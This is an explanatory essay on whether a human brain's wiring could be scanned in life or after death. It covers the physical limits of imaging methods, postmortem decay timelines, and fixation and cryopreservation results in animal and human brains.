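A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner uses a strong magnetic field to line up a small fraction of the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water. A radio pulse tips the nuclei, and they give off a faint radio signal as they recover. Each voxel's signal comes from the nuclei inside it, so halving a voxel's width leaves an eighth of the signal. Repeating the measurement reduces the noise, but only by the square root of the increase in scanning time, so restoring the original image quality takes 64 times as long.

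*World premiere living brain imaged with unrivaled clarity*, from the French research agency CEA, describes the agency's Iseult machine as the most powerful MRI scanner in the world, with a field of 11.7 teslas. Iseult imaged living volunteers' brains in about four minutes, in voxels of 0.2 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre, each with the volume of a few thousand neurons. One of these voxels would hold five trillion cubes 20 nanometres wide. Scanning at that resolution with the same machine and the same image quality would take about 10²⁰ years.

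Water also moves during the scan, which is a much more basic obstacle than a weak magnet or a restless patient. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, calculate that a water molecule moves about 37 micrometres in a tenth of a second, a typical time for one measurement. This movement blurs anything smaller. To keep it below 20 nanometres, the scanner would have to finish each measurement in about 30 nanoseconds. Telling neighbouring cubes apart that quickly would require the magnetic field to change across the head about 200 million times as steeply as Marblestone and colleagues assume.

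### Light and sound

Brain tissue scatters light. Near-infrared light with a wavelength of 800 nanometres travels about 200 micrometres through a living brain before scattering, according to Du, Di and colleagues (2021), in *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens*. Less than 1% gets through a millimetre unscattered, and about one part in 10²² gets through a centimetre. Some microscopes use infrared pulses that make tissue glow only where the beam is focused, but they reach only about a millimetre deep, while the deepest parts of a human brain are several centimetres down.

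Engineers could correct for some of the scattering by measuring how a particular piece of tissue bends light. Even then, images from an ordinary light microscope would be too blurry to trace thin axons. Expansion microscopy gets around this blur by swelling the tissue, which nobody could survive.

Ultrasound passes through tissue more easily, but its wavelength is too long. At 100 megahertz the wavelength is 15 micrometres, and Marblestone and colleagues estimate that each centimetre of brain weakens the sound 100,000-fold. Bone absorbs far more. A wavelength of 20 nanometres would require a frequency of 75 gigahertz. Even if absorption rose only in proportion to frequency, sound at that frequency would lose more than half its power every micrometre.

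### The X-ray dose

X-rays have a short enough wavelength and can pass through a whole head, as they do in a hospital CT scan, but the radiation dose is a problem. Howells, Beetz and colleagues explain in *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage* why the dose follows the same fourth-power rule as in dead tissue. Suppose the smallest feature worth seeing is a cube of width *d*. Its contrast *C* with its surroundings is proportional to *d*, because a smaller cube disturbs the beam less. At least 25/*C*² photons must hit the cube for it to be reliably distinguishable from random variation in the number of photons. Its face has an area of *d*², so the number of photons per unit area must be at least 25/(*C*²*d*²), which is proportional to 1/*d*⁴.

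A three-dimensional scan requires pictures from many angles, but this does not change the total dose. A theorem from 1976 shows that a three-dimensional image needs the same dose as a flat one of equal quality and resolution, so the scanner can divide that dose among all the views.

Howells and colleagues compared the dose needed to image protein surrounded by water with the dose that frozen samples tolerate before their details blur. The two doses are equal at a resolution of about 10 nanometres, where the researchers' fit to the damage data gives about a billion grays (joules of absorbed energy per kilogram). PNNL's *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003) gives about 4.5 grays as the dose that, with minimal medical care, kills half of people within 60 days. ORISE, an American institute that trains people for radiation emergencies, gives 3.5 to 4 grays for healthy young adults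 without treatment.

The table applies the fourth-power rule to that billion grays and to the 380 million grays that Bosch and colleagues needed to reach a resolution of about 50 nanometres in tests on stained mouse brain.

| Resolution | Theoretical dose (grays) | Dose based on the mouse tests (grays) | Theoretical dose as a multiple of 4.5 grays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nm | 1.6 million | 380 million (measured) | 360,000 |
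| 20 nm | 60 million | 15 billion | 14 million |
| 10 nm | 1 billion | 230 billion | 220 million |

Even the theoretical dose for a resolution of 20 nanometres would deliver more than 20 times the energy needed to boil the brain dry. Spread over 50 years, it would still come to more than 3,000 grays a day. Better detectors could bring real experiments closer to the theoretical dose, but that dose is itself millions of times too high. A dose of 4.5 grays would give a resolution of about 1.2 micrometres at best, 24 times the width of the thinnest axons.

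A real head would need more than this, because the theoretical figures ignore its thickness. X-rays of 15 kiloelectronvolts, an energy that suits small tissue samples, fall to about a third of their strength after 0.65 centimetres. More energetic X-rays penetrate further but produce less contrast. For dead tissue, however, Du and colleagues calculate that centimetre-thick specimens could be imaged at a resolution of 20 nanometres within a dose limit of a billion grays.

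### Activity and structure

Most instruments for studying living brains record activity, which is a different task from recording structure. To follow every neuron's pulses, an instrument has to take about a thousand readings a second, but it only has to distinguish neighbouring neurons. Mouse cortex has about one neuron for every cube 22 micrometres wide. A structural scan needs voxels about a billion times smaller in volume, but it has to read each one only once.

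A recording of activity also misses whatever is inactive at the time. If a man doesn't think about his first school while he is in the scanner, the recording may not reveal the memories of it stored in his synapses.

Researchers could in principle work out the connections by stimulating each neuron and watching which others respond, as they have done in the roundworm. Stimulating a human brain's 86 billion neurons one at a time, for a tenth of a second each, would take about 270 years. Stimulating many neurons that are far apart at once would be faster, but researchers would still need to record the responses of all the others. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and that microscopes can follow about a million in a mouse's cortex using an indirect chemical signal. Nobody has recorded individual pulses from more than 90% of the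 neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

Marblestone and colleagues asked how physics would limit the recording of a living mouse's brain. They assumed that the equipment must not warm the brain by more than 2 °C, which limits its power to about 40 milliwatts. They also assumed that it must not take up more than 1% of the brain's volume, a limit they call a first guess. Recording one bit per neuron per millisecond would produce about 100 gigabits a second for the whole brain.

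Electrodes can't easily meet these requirements because each detects neurons only within about 130 micrometres. Each also can't separate the pulses of more than about 100 neurons, since too many would overlap. A mouse brain would therefore need at least 750,000 electrodes. A human brain would need about 860 million, and ten times that number with the pulse-sorting software available in 2013.

Engineered enzymes inside each neuron could record its activity without wires. They would copy DNA and make more mistakes when the neuron was active, leaving a record in the DNA. Marblestone and colleagues found no physical law against this, but reading the DNA from every neuron would normally mean taking the brain apart, so researchers would have to wait until after death.

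### Getting a petabyte out of the head

Transmitting the wiring data would be easier than collecting it. Sending a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) out of a living head in a day would require about 93 gigabits a second. Over a year, it would require about 250 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a good home internet connection. Marblestone and colleagues think infrared light or ultrasound could carry 100 gigabits a second out of a mouse brain, because many small transmitters could work side by side without interfering. Microwave wavelengths are too long for this.

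Heat would not rule it out either. Simple wireless identification tags used about 78 trillionths of a joule per bit in 2013. Sending a petabyte at that efficiency would take about 620 kilojoules, or an average of 7 watts over a day or 0.02 watts over a year. The mouse limit of 40 milliwatts, scaled up by brain volume, allows about 100 watts for a human brain. This comparison is rough, and heat concentrated in one spot could still do damage.

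Other kinds of data would be much harder to transmit:

| What leaves the head | Bits per second | Power at 2013 tag efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One petabyte of wiring, over a year | 250 million | 0.02 watts |
| One petabyte of wiring, over a day | 93 billion | 7 watts |
| Activity of 86 billion neurons, at one bit per millisecond | 86 trillion | 7 kilowatts |
| Two zettabytes of raw images, over a year | 500 trillion | 40 kilowatts |

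The wiring is manageable only if a device inside the head first reduces its measurements to a short list of synapses. A camera in the brain that sent out pictures would need too much wiring.

### Machines inside the brain

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed in 2005 that billions of microscopic robots could travel through the brain's capillaries and scan the neurons from close range. Nuno Martins, Robert Freitas and colleagues made a more specific proposal in 2019. They described three types of robot that would leave the bloodstream and settle inside neurons, inside glia and beside synapses. Together, the robots would send out up to 6 × 10¹⁶ bits a second through optical fibres with a total volume of 30 cubic centimetres.

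A robot touching a synapse would avoid the main problem with outside scanners, which must send a beam through centimetres of tissue. It might measure the synapse mechanically or chemically, and possibly identify receptors that electron microscopes miss.

If a robot sat at every synapse and together they took up 1% of a human brain's volume, each could be at most about a quarter to half a micrometre wide. To stay within the heat limit, each could use at most a trillionth of a watt. The fibres alone would take up 2.5% of the brain, more than the 1% that Marblestone and colleagues assume is safe, though a patient might tolerate more if the fibres went in gradually.

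Fewer, slower robots look more plausible. A billion cell-sized robots, each 10 micrometres wide, would occupy less than a tenth of 1% of the brain. To map 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses in a year, each robot would have to handle one synapse every 30 seconds to five minutes. Each robot could use about 100 nanowatts. Marblestone and colleagues describe a wireless implant that used 25 times as much, 2.5 microwatts per recording channel. The implant measured 250 by 450 micrometres, far too large to pass through a capillary.

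None of this breaks a physical law. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, billions of times less than the energy the identification tags used. Some immune cells cross from the blood into brain tissue, and others can swallow objects 20 micrometres wide, so Marblestone and colleagues suggest that cells might carry tiny chips into the brain.

Engineering the robots is the difficult part. They would need power, navigation and a way to report their positions. They would have to move between tightly packed fibres without tearing them, avoid blocking blood vessels and causing strokes, and survive the immune system. Each would also have to identify the two neurons that meet at a synapse, either by following both fibres or by reading a molecular label like the protein barcodes used in mice. Nobody has built a robot that can do this in a living brain.

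The brain would also change during the scan. Some synapses would form, disappear or change strength over the year, so the finished map might combine connections that never existed at the same time. A faster scan would reduce this problem but leave less time to scan each synapse.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a different procedure in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain and builds a simulation of it. The patient can switch between the simulation and the real tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the simulation until the two feel the same. The surgeon then removes that layer and starts on the next. The patient stays alive at each step, but the procedure destroys the brain.

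Moravec's procedure has one advantage over scanning a dead brain, because the surgeon can check each part of the model against the living tissue before removing that tissue. But the scanner and the emulation must both work in real time, and the emulation must be connected to the remaining brain at every fibre the surgeon cuts. Replacing 86 billion neurons in a year would mean finishing about 2,700 every second. Moravec imagined the surgeon relying partly on high-resolution magnetic resonance, but water would still blur the image if the scanner were moved closer. Other sensors might avoid that problem, but current electrodes fall far short of recording every neuron in even a thin layer.

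The limits on MRI, ultrasound and X-rays would apply even to a superintelligent system, though it might overcome the engineering problems.

### Models built from brain scans

Living people can already provide much coarser records. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model that predicts how a brain will respond. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person.

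The researchers will use two kinds of scanner. A 7-tesla MRI machine will track blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, at a scale of about a millimetre. Wearable sensors will detect the brain's magnetic fields, which change from one millisecond to the next. In the first set of experiments, participants will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

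According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team will measure the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with recordings from conditions left out of training, with other groups' data and with simpler models. The institute also hopes that a model that matches both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will infer activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". This might work for patterns that most brains share. It is much less likely to recover one person's synapses, because each cubic millimetre contains millions of them and many different arrangements could produce the same average signal.

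The amount of data illustrates the gap. If the MRI scanner ran for all 140 hours, making one image a second and storing two bytes for each cubic millimetre of brain, it would collect about 1.2 terabytes per person, roughly a thousandth of a petabyte. Much of that would be noise or repetition.

The approach's scientific value is itself disputed. Bing Brunton, whose group made the worm-controlled virtual fly, and Patrick Mineault debated in November 2026 whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta and Neuralink are among the other organisations that have released or started building such models. A model could pass all of Stanford's tests without containing anything a participant remembers about their own life. The tests check whether it predicts brain activity, and private memories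 may have almost no effect on how a person's brain responds to a film clip.

### Imitations built from interviews

Copying what people say, without scanning their brains, is cheaper still. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer surveys as that person would. The participants took the same surveys, then repeated them two weeks later.

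The second round mattered because people don't always repeat their own answers. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own. If someone answered 80% of the questions the same way in both rounds, a model with that score would match their answers on 68% of them.

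This score is impressive for two hours of conversation, but much of it requires little knowledge of the individual. Models given only demographic details, such as age and political views, scored about 71%. Opinions also tend to go together, so someone's answers on a few subjects help predict the rest. Memories of particular events are much less predictable.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about ten bits a second, which gives about 72,000 bits for a two-hour interview. Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers is more than 10,000 times larger. Letters, photographs and years of messages would add a great deal, and could make an imitation convincing even to friends. But the imitation, like the model trained on a diary, would still have to invent any memory that nobody had recorded.

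## How quickly does a brain lose its information after death?

A brain stops working within seconds of losing its blood supply, but most of its wiring probably stays readable for several hours at room temperature, and for a day or more if the body is refrigerated. These times are uncertain because few researchers have examined dead brains in enough detail to map their wiring, and their results conflict. *Postmortem changes in brain cell structure* (Krassner, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 studies of how brain cells change shape between death and preservation, and found no single point at which the cells' structure disappears.

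### From seconds to days

The brain loses its oxygen, consciousness and overall electrical activity within seconds after blood stops flowing, according to *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019). Glucose and ATP, the molecule that powers most work in a cell, run out within minutes.

Cells need ATP to pump out sodium. Without it, sodium and chloride build up inside the cell, water usually follows, and the cell swells. Astrocytes, a type of glia, tend to swell the most, and one study found them enlarged five minutes after death. Swelling this early can reverse if conditions improve. *Rapid Neuronal Ultrastructure Disruption and Recovery during Spreading Depolarization-Induced Cytotoxic Edema* (Kirov, Fomitcheva and Sword, 2020) describes neurons whose fine structure broke down and recovered quickly.

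Calcium also leaks into the cell and activates enzymes that cut up proteins. Later, more enzymes escape from lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. Without enzymes, the bonds that hold proteins together would last for centuries, so most decay in the first day is the cells digesting themselves. Bacteria usually become important only after that.

Over the following hours, bubbles of fluid form inside the cells, and the cell membranes blister, leak and eventually tear. A torn cell can keep its outline for a while because a mesh of protein supports it from within. Krassner and colleagues think a cell's shape becomes unrecoverable mainly when this mesh dissolves. Over days the whole brain softens and eventually turns to paste or liquid.

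This slow timetable is consistent with the severe brain damage a person can suffer after a few minutes without blood. That damage develops hours to days after blood flow returns, through processes of cell death that need ATP. If blood flow never returns, cells lack the ATP to carry them out.

### Function, viability and structure

The brain loses function within seconds, but many of its inactive cells stay viable for hours, before its readable structure is lost. These cells can work again if their supplies are restored. In 1998 Serge Charpak and Etienne Audinat left the brains of dead rats in the skull at room temperature, then cut slices and gave them oxygen. Neurons behaved normally after delays of up to five hours, but the researchers could not record from any after 12 hours. In 2018 another group recorded repeated electrical pulses in neurons from a human brain collected 2 hours and 45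 minutes after death, but found none in brains collected after more than four hours. Human brain cells removed within eight hours of death can also grow in a dish, according to *Clarifying the paradigm for the ethics of donation and transplantation*.

Vrselja and colleagues tried to restore a large, intact brain. They took pig brains from slaughterhouses and, four hours after death, connected the main arteries to a pump. For six hours, the pump circulated a fluid with no blood cells, containing oxygen-carrying haemoglobin and drugs to protect the brain's cells. The brains began using oxygen and glucose again. Their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and glia reacted to a bacterial toxin. Neurons in slices later cut from the hippocampus could fire.

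No coordinated electrical activity returned to the whole brain. The fluid contained drugs that suppress neurons, and these washed out of the slices, so they may explain some of the difference between the slices and the whole brain. The pigs were six to eight months old, and young brains may tolerate a lack of oxygen better than older ones. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes later experiments that added a liver to a similar circuit, with delays of up to four hours before perfusion (pumping fluid through the blood vessels).

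Four hours without blood had not destroyed the membranes and ion channels of the neurons that recovered, which is the important result for scanning. The experiment did not test whether those neurons had kept their connections or whether the pigs' memories had survived. Untreated brains left in the skull at room temperature for ten hours looked much worse. Their neurons were shrunken and disintegrating, and many of their synaptic vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold neurotransmitter, were gone. Myelin, the fatty insulation around many axons, and the dense patch of protein on the receiving side of a synapse were sturdier and survived.

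### Counting synapses

Electron microscope studies disagree widely about how long synapses last after death. In 1990 Petit and LeBoutillier found that rat brains lost 60 to 70% of their visible synapses within 15 hours. In human cortex, Gibson and Tomlinson reported in 1979 that the number of recognisable synapses fell by 77% by 33 hours, then stayed about the same until 69 hours. Yet a 2001 study of mammalian brains found no significant decrease after two days, and a 2013 study obtained usable images of human synapses up to 100 hours after death. The 2013 study described keeping the body at 4 to 6 °C as essential.

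Krassner and colleagues suspect that many of the missing synapses were still there but hard to recognise. Petit and LeBoutillier counted a synapse only if they could see vesicles, and as their count fell, they found more contacts without vesicles. Gibson and Tomlinson saw no synapses falling apart and thought swollen astrocytes had squashed them. If synapses were dissolving in large numbers, microscopists should often see half-dissolved ones, but they rarely report any.

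This explanation is plausible, though even if it is right, a scanner might not find the hidden synapses. Most of these studies used single thin sections. A three-dimensional scan might follow a squashed synapse from one section to the next, but it might fail if swelling had pressed neighbouring membranes together. Andrew McKenzie, one of the review's authors, advocates brain preservation and may be inclined towards the hopeful interpretation, but many of the studies the review draws on were not about preservation.

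### What fades first

The exact shapes of a brain's structures change first. One study found that synapses had flattened and thickened within a minute of death, which matters because a scan would estimate a synapse's strength partly from its size. More encouragingly, a study of human tissue found no link between the time since death and the average size of dendritic spines for up to 28 hours. But the average can stay the same while individual spines swell or shrink, which would distort the size differences between them.

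The positions of some molecules become indistinct within hours. Synaptophysin, a protein of synaptic vesicles, normally shows up as distinct spots under a microscope. In one experiment the spots disappeared after four hours at 22 °C and after 12 hours at 4 °C. The total amounts of many proteins barely change for a day or two, so the molecules may still be present even when their original positions can no longer be determined.

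Dendrites and axons swell in some places and narrow in others until they look beaded. In dog brains kept at about 25 °C, most axons had begun to look beaded by 36 hours, but they were still largely intact at 48 hours. Myelin is even more durable, since its layers separate early but each stays continuous.

Antibody labels can make the damage look worse than it is. In rats, an antibody for MAP2, a protein in dendrites, no longer showed even the main dendrites after a day. Stains that bind to many kinds of molecule often show dendrites for longer, which suggests that the protein disappears before the dendrite does. A scan that relied on antibodies would therefore need ones that bind to molecules that last longer after death.

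Decay is also uneven across the brain. Small neurons in the cerebellum, called granule cells, break down unusually fast, and one study of monkeys found significant changes there within 20 minutes. Granule cells make up most of the brain's neurons, so a scan could miss a large share of them even if the cortex were in good condition. The damage also depends on the cause of death. A long illness that deprives the brain of oxygen starts the damage early and makes the tissue more acidic, which activates some of the digestive enzymes. Sudden deaths usually avoid this, but a poison that attacks the brain directly could cause a different pattern of damage.

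### Working back to the original

Damage destroys information only when two different brains would leave the same remains. An axon that has swollen into beads still runs between the same two neurons, so software could trace it. If the axon has broken into fragments that lie among thousands of similar ones, several reconstructions may fit equally well, and no amount of computing can identify the right one from the fragments alone.

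Krassner and colleagues similarly distinguish geometry, such as a cell's volume, from topology, meaning which parts connect to which. Geometry starts to change within minutes, while topology seems to last much longer. They suggest that software could reverse some common kinds of damage, such as separated layers of myelin. One group has used models to correct a three-dimensional reconstruction for shrinkage of the space between cells.

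Molecules that have drifted are harder to trace back to where they started. In a uniform liquid with no barriers, software could estimate a cloud of molecules' starting point by measuring how far it had spread. Dead tissue is full of barriers that gradually break down, and enzymes destroy some of the molecules as they drift, so software would have to compare the patterns left by many kinds of molecule. Even a perfect method would eventually fail, and nobody knows how much a brain can decay before its connections become ambiguous.

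### Blocked blood vessels

Delay also makes the brain harder to preserve. The quickest way to get preservative to every part of a large brain is through its blood vessels, which run close to nearly every cell. But after even a short interruption in circulation, blood may not flow through the smallest vessels again when the pressure returns, which is called the no-reflow phenomenon.

In a 1968 experiment, Ames and colleagues washed the blood out of rabbits' brains and stopped the flow for 15 minutes. Fine carbon particles in suspension could still pass through the vessels afterwards, but blood could not, possibly because the vessels had become too narrow for red cells. Swollen astrocytes squeeze capillaries from outside, and the cells lining the vessels also swell. *Endothelial edema precedes blood-brain barrier breakdown in early time points* reports that the share of vessels with an undamaged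 lining fell between 30 minutes and four hours after researchers blocked an artery in laboratory animals' brains. Clots can block other vessels.

*Vascular and Neuronal Ischemic Damage in Cryonics Patients* (Best, 2012) concludes that a loss of blood flow damages blood vessels more readily than neurons. A brain could therefore still contain all its connections when someone reached it, then lose them because damaged vessels kept preservative out. The conclusion was awkward for Best's employer, the Cryonics Institute, which stores bodies in the hope of reviving them.

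The pig experiment suggests that the choice of fluid matters a lot. Vrselja and colleagues also pumped a simpler fluid through some brains after the same four-hour delay. Flow deteriorated and had stopped in all of them by the end of six hours, leaving severe swelling and tissue damage, while the specially designed fluid still reached the capillaries. A preservative would have to reach the whole brain before it hardened the tissue or made the swelling worse, though it would not have to keep flowing for six hours.

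Brain banks often immerse the brain in preservative rather than perfusing it. Garrood, Thorn and colleagues (2025) examine this method in *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking*. The preservative soaks in from the surface while the centre continues to decay. In one study of monkeys, brains perfused an hour after death had about as much damage as brains immersed immediately.

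### How much cooling helps

Cold slows enzymes, diffusion and bacteria. Chemical reactions in living things typically run about twice as fast, or slightly more, for each 10 °C rise in temperature. De Wolf, Phaedra and colleagues (2020) kept dead rats at either 37 °C or 0 °C and examined the cortex with an electron microscope. Their results, in *Ultrastructural Characterization of Prolonged Normothermic and Cold Cerebral Ischemia*, give a similar factor for brain decay.

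| Sign of decay in rat cortex | Time at 37 °C | Time at 0 °C | Implied slowing per 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking vessels and clumped DNA | 1 hour | 24 hours | 2.4 times |
| Degraded synapses | 6 hours | 1 week | 2.5 times |
| Advanced cell breakdown | 36 hours | 2 months | 2.7 times |

If decay slows 2.5-fold for every 10 °C of cooling, its speed at temperature *T* (in °C) is 2.5^((*T* − 37)/10) times its speed at body temperature. This factor is about a quarter at 22 °C and a twentieth at 4 °C.

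A human brain inside a skull takes a long time to cool, however. Krassner and colleagues cite a finding that it can take 20 to 30 hours to reach the temperature of an 8 °C refrigerator. This roughly matches a simple model in which the difference between the brain's temperature and its surroundings shrinks by an eighth every hour. Adding up the decay as the brain cools gives the equivalent time at a constant 37 °C:

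| Time since death | Room at 22 °C | Refrigerator at 4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 55 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 6 hours | 4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 1 day | 10 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 days | 22 hours | 6.6 hours |

Refrigeration makes little difference in the first hour because the brain is still warm, but after three days it has prevented about 70% of the decay. By this calculation, a human brain would reach the point at which synapses had degraded in de Wolf's rats after about 11 hours in the room, or about 60 hours in the refrigerator. Human brains probably decay more slowly than rats' brains, so the real times may be longer. If the slowing factor were 2 instead of 2.5, three days in the refrigerator would equal 11 hours at body temperature.

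The calculation leaves out bacteria, which cold suppresses even more strongly. In sheep brains, a chemical change that researchers attributed to bacterial decay began after about 30 hours at 26 °C, but after about 700 hours at 4 °C.

### What is probably readable

The table below combines these results for a typical adult whose brain was healthy before death. "Data" means researchers have examined brains, mostly from animals, under roughly those conditions. Even these entries involve some judgement, because none of the studies described here tried to trace all the wiring in a block of tissue at each interval. "Estimate" means the entry relies on the cooling calculation or on results from other intervals.

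| Time since death | At room temperature | Basis | Refrigerated | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Nearly all wiring, with slight changes to the shapes of synapses | Data | The same, since the brain is still warm | Estimate |
| 1 hour | Nearly all wiring, but less reliable synapse sizes | Data | Almost the same | Estimate |
| 6 hours | Most wiring, though many synapses may be hard to recognise | Data, conflicting | Most wiring, in slightly better condition | Estimate |
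| 1 day | Many axons and larger dendrites, with doubtful synapses and fine branches | Data, conflicting | Most wiring, but many uncertain synapses | Data, conflicting |
| 3 days | Some cell bodies and thick fibres, but probably not a usable map | Estimate | Much of the wiring in good cases, with many gaps | Data, limited and conflicting |

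## Can a brain be preserved first and scanned later?

A brain, or at least its wiring, can probably be preserved first and scanned later if someone reaches it in time. Researchers have preserved whole pig brains so well that the connections between neurons looked traceable in the samples they examined, and chemically fixed brains keep much of their structure for decades. If scanning can wait, only preservation is urgent. Scanning eight billion brains over 50 years would mean about five scans a second, instead of the 250 needed to finish in one year.

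### Fixation by pump and by soaking

Laboratories and brain banks usually preserve brains with aldehydes, small reactive molecules that chemically link proteins into a gel. This stops the enzymes that would otherwise digest the cell and keeps membranes close to their original positions. Formaldehyde, the active ingredient of formalin, spreads through tissue quickly but binds slowly. Glutaraldehyde binds faster and more firmly.

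Pumping fixative through the arteries works well in anaesthetised animals but is unreliable in people who have already died, whose blood vessels may be blocked or diseased. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, soaked human brains in formalin instead.

Soaking is slow because the time a molecule takes to diffuse through tissue rises with the square of the distance. If fixative moves 2 millimetres into the brain in the first hour, it will take about a day to reach a depth of 1 centimetre and more than nine days to reach 3 centimetres. Meanwhile, the centre keeps decaying. A bare brain in a refrigerated bath cools within a few hours, which slows the decay, so its synapses would take four or five days to degrade as much as those in de Wolf and colleagues' warm rats. On these assumptions, synapses deeper than about 2 centimetres would degrade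 that much before the fixative reached them. The limit would be about 1 centimetre if the fixative moved half as far in the first hour.

Most of the cortex is closer to the surface than that, and fluid can also enter the brain's folds and inner chambers. The deep white matter is more of a worry because it contains the long fibres that connect distant regions. Cutting the brain into slabs 1 centimetre thick would let fixative reach the middle of each slab in about six hours, but would also cut every fibre that crosses between slabs.

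### How long fixed brains last

Fixed brains can stay in a jar of preservative at room temperature or in a refrigerator. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that this method appears to keep cell structure and several classes of molecule intact for decades. In one of their images, neurons in human cortex still look intact after 25 years in fixative. Storage for centuries is much less certain. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap, suggests heating fixed brains to speed up their ageing and reveal problems early.

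Molecular labelling survives preservation less well than structure does. *Perfusion fixation in brain banking*, a systematic review, cites studies in which antibodies gradually stopped recognising certain proteins in stored tissue, including NeuN, a standard marker of neurons. *Comparison of histological procedures and antigenicity of human post-mortem brains* reports no labelled cells for some markers in three formalin-fixed specimens from a brain bank.

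A protein may still be present when a stain fails to show it, because the fixative keeps adding bridges for years, and these can hide the part of the protein that the antibody recognises. A future scanner using a different label might still find it. Other losses look permanent. According to *Human Brain Lipidomics*, formaldehyde rapidly degrades one common family of membrane lipids but has little effect on several others. Small molecules that don't bind to the gel can wash out altogether. These losses are probably tolerable if a faithful copy needs only the wiring and the main proteins at each synapse. If it needs more, storage could destroy details that no later scan would recover.

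### Cold storage without fixation

Cold slows these reactions, but ice crystals tear membranes and push cells apart. To avoid ice, researchers replace much of the tissue's water with cryoprotectants, antifreeze chemicals such as ethylene glycol. With enough cryoprotectant and fast enough cooling, the tissue vitrifies, meaning it becomes a glassy solid without forming ice.

Unlike fixed tissue, vitrified tissue can sometimes work again after rewarming. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) took slices of mouse brain 350 micrometres thick, soaked them in a 59% solution of cryoprotectants, cooled them to −196 °C and kept them in cold storage for up to a week. After rewarming, neurons in the hippocampus fired and passed signals to one another. Their synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation,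 a lasting increase in strength that many neuroscientists consider a basis of learning. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports similar success with clusters of human brain cells grown in a dish.

Whole mouse brains were much harder to preserve. Water leaves the brain through the walls of its blood vessels faster than cryoprotectants enter. When German and colleagues added cryoprotectant gradually, the brains shrank to 45% of their normal mass, and none recovered any synaptic response. Alternating full-strength cryoprotectant with a plain carrier fluid limited the loss of mass to about 30%. The team then stored brains at −140 °C for up to eight days, but only about one attempt in three produced working slices. A human brain is much larger, so its centre would cool and warm far more slowly.

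In early 2026 the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy released a study of brains perfused with M22, a strong mixture of cryoprotectants. According to its abstract, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, rabbit brains showed no visible ice damage but shrank enough to obscure their anatomy. The human samples came from a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critique of the study, explains that his brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and that perfusion began three hours after death. His samples formed no ice, and some neurons regained their normal shape when researchers partly diluted the M22. But the team examined the rehydrated tissue only with a light microscope, so nobody knows whether its wiring can be traced.

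### Fixing first, then cooling

In 2015 Aurelia Song and Fahy published a method that combines the two approaches, called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. They pumped fixative through the brain to hold its cells in place, then added cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid severe shrinkage. In rabbits, they used 3% glutaraldehyde followed by 65% ethylene glycol. Fixation kills the cells, so the method preserves their structure but rules out restarting them. If the cold storage fails, the brain is still chemically preserved.

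The method won two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit led by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth. The larger prize required preserving the connectome of a large mammal's whole brain in a way that would last more than 100 years. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that Hayworth watched the team perfuse a live rabbit. For the larger prize, he saw a pig's brain taken out of storage at −135 °C, watched it warm up and found no ice damage when it was cut into blocks.

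Hayworth then took thin sections away and imaged a roughly random spot in each of four with an ion-beam electron microscope, using voxels 16 nanometres wide. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reports that the synapses looked as good as those in ordinary connectomics samples and the fibres appeared traceable. The worst flaw was clumps of lipid inside cells, which didn't seem to interfere with tracing. The four highest-resolution image volumes add up to about 22,000 cubic micrometres, less than a billionth of the brain. They are good evidence about typical tissue but could easily have missed a few badly preserved patches.

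### Starting after the heart stops

Song's team began working on these animals before they died. Places that allow assisted dying don't permit this for human patients, so preservation has to wait until a patient is legally dead. Song, who went on to found the preservation company Nectome, once perfused the brain of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after his death. She considers it the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen. But some regions received no fluid, and Hayworth judged that the wiring couldn't be traced in images from a region the fluid had reached.

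Nectome's experiments on pigs suggest that 90 minutes is far too long. The abstract of its 2026 study, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, gives a limit of about 14 minutes between cardiac arrest and starting to wash out the blood. By starting within that time, the team obtained brains that looked traceable under an electron microscope. In one pig, the surgery took four and a half minutes.

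The 14-minute limit comes from the blood vessels rather than the wiring, so a better fluid might extend it. The fluid that Vrselja and colleagues used worked in pig brains after a much longer delay, but it contained no fixative.

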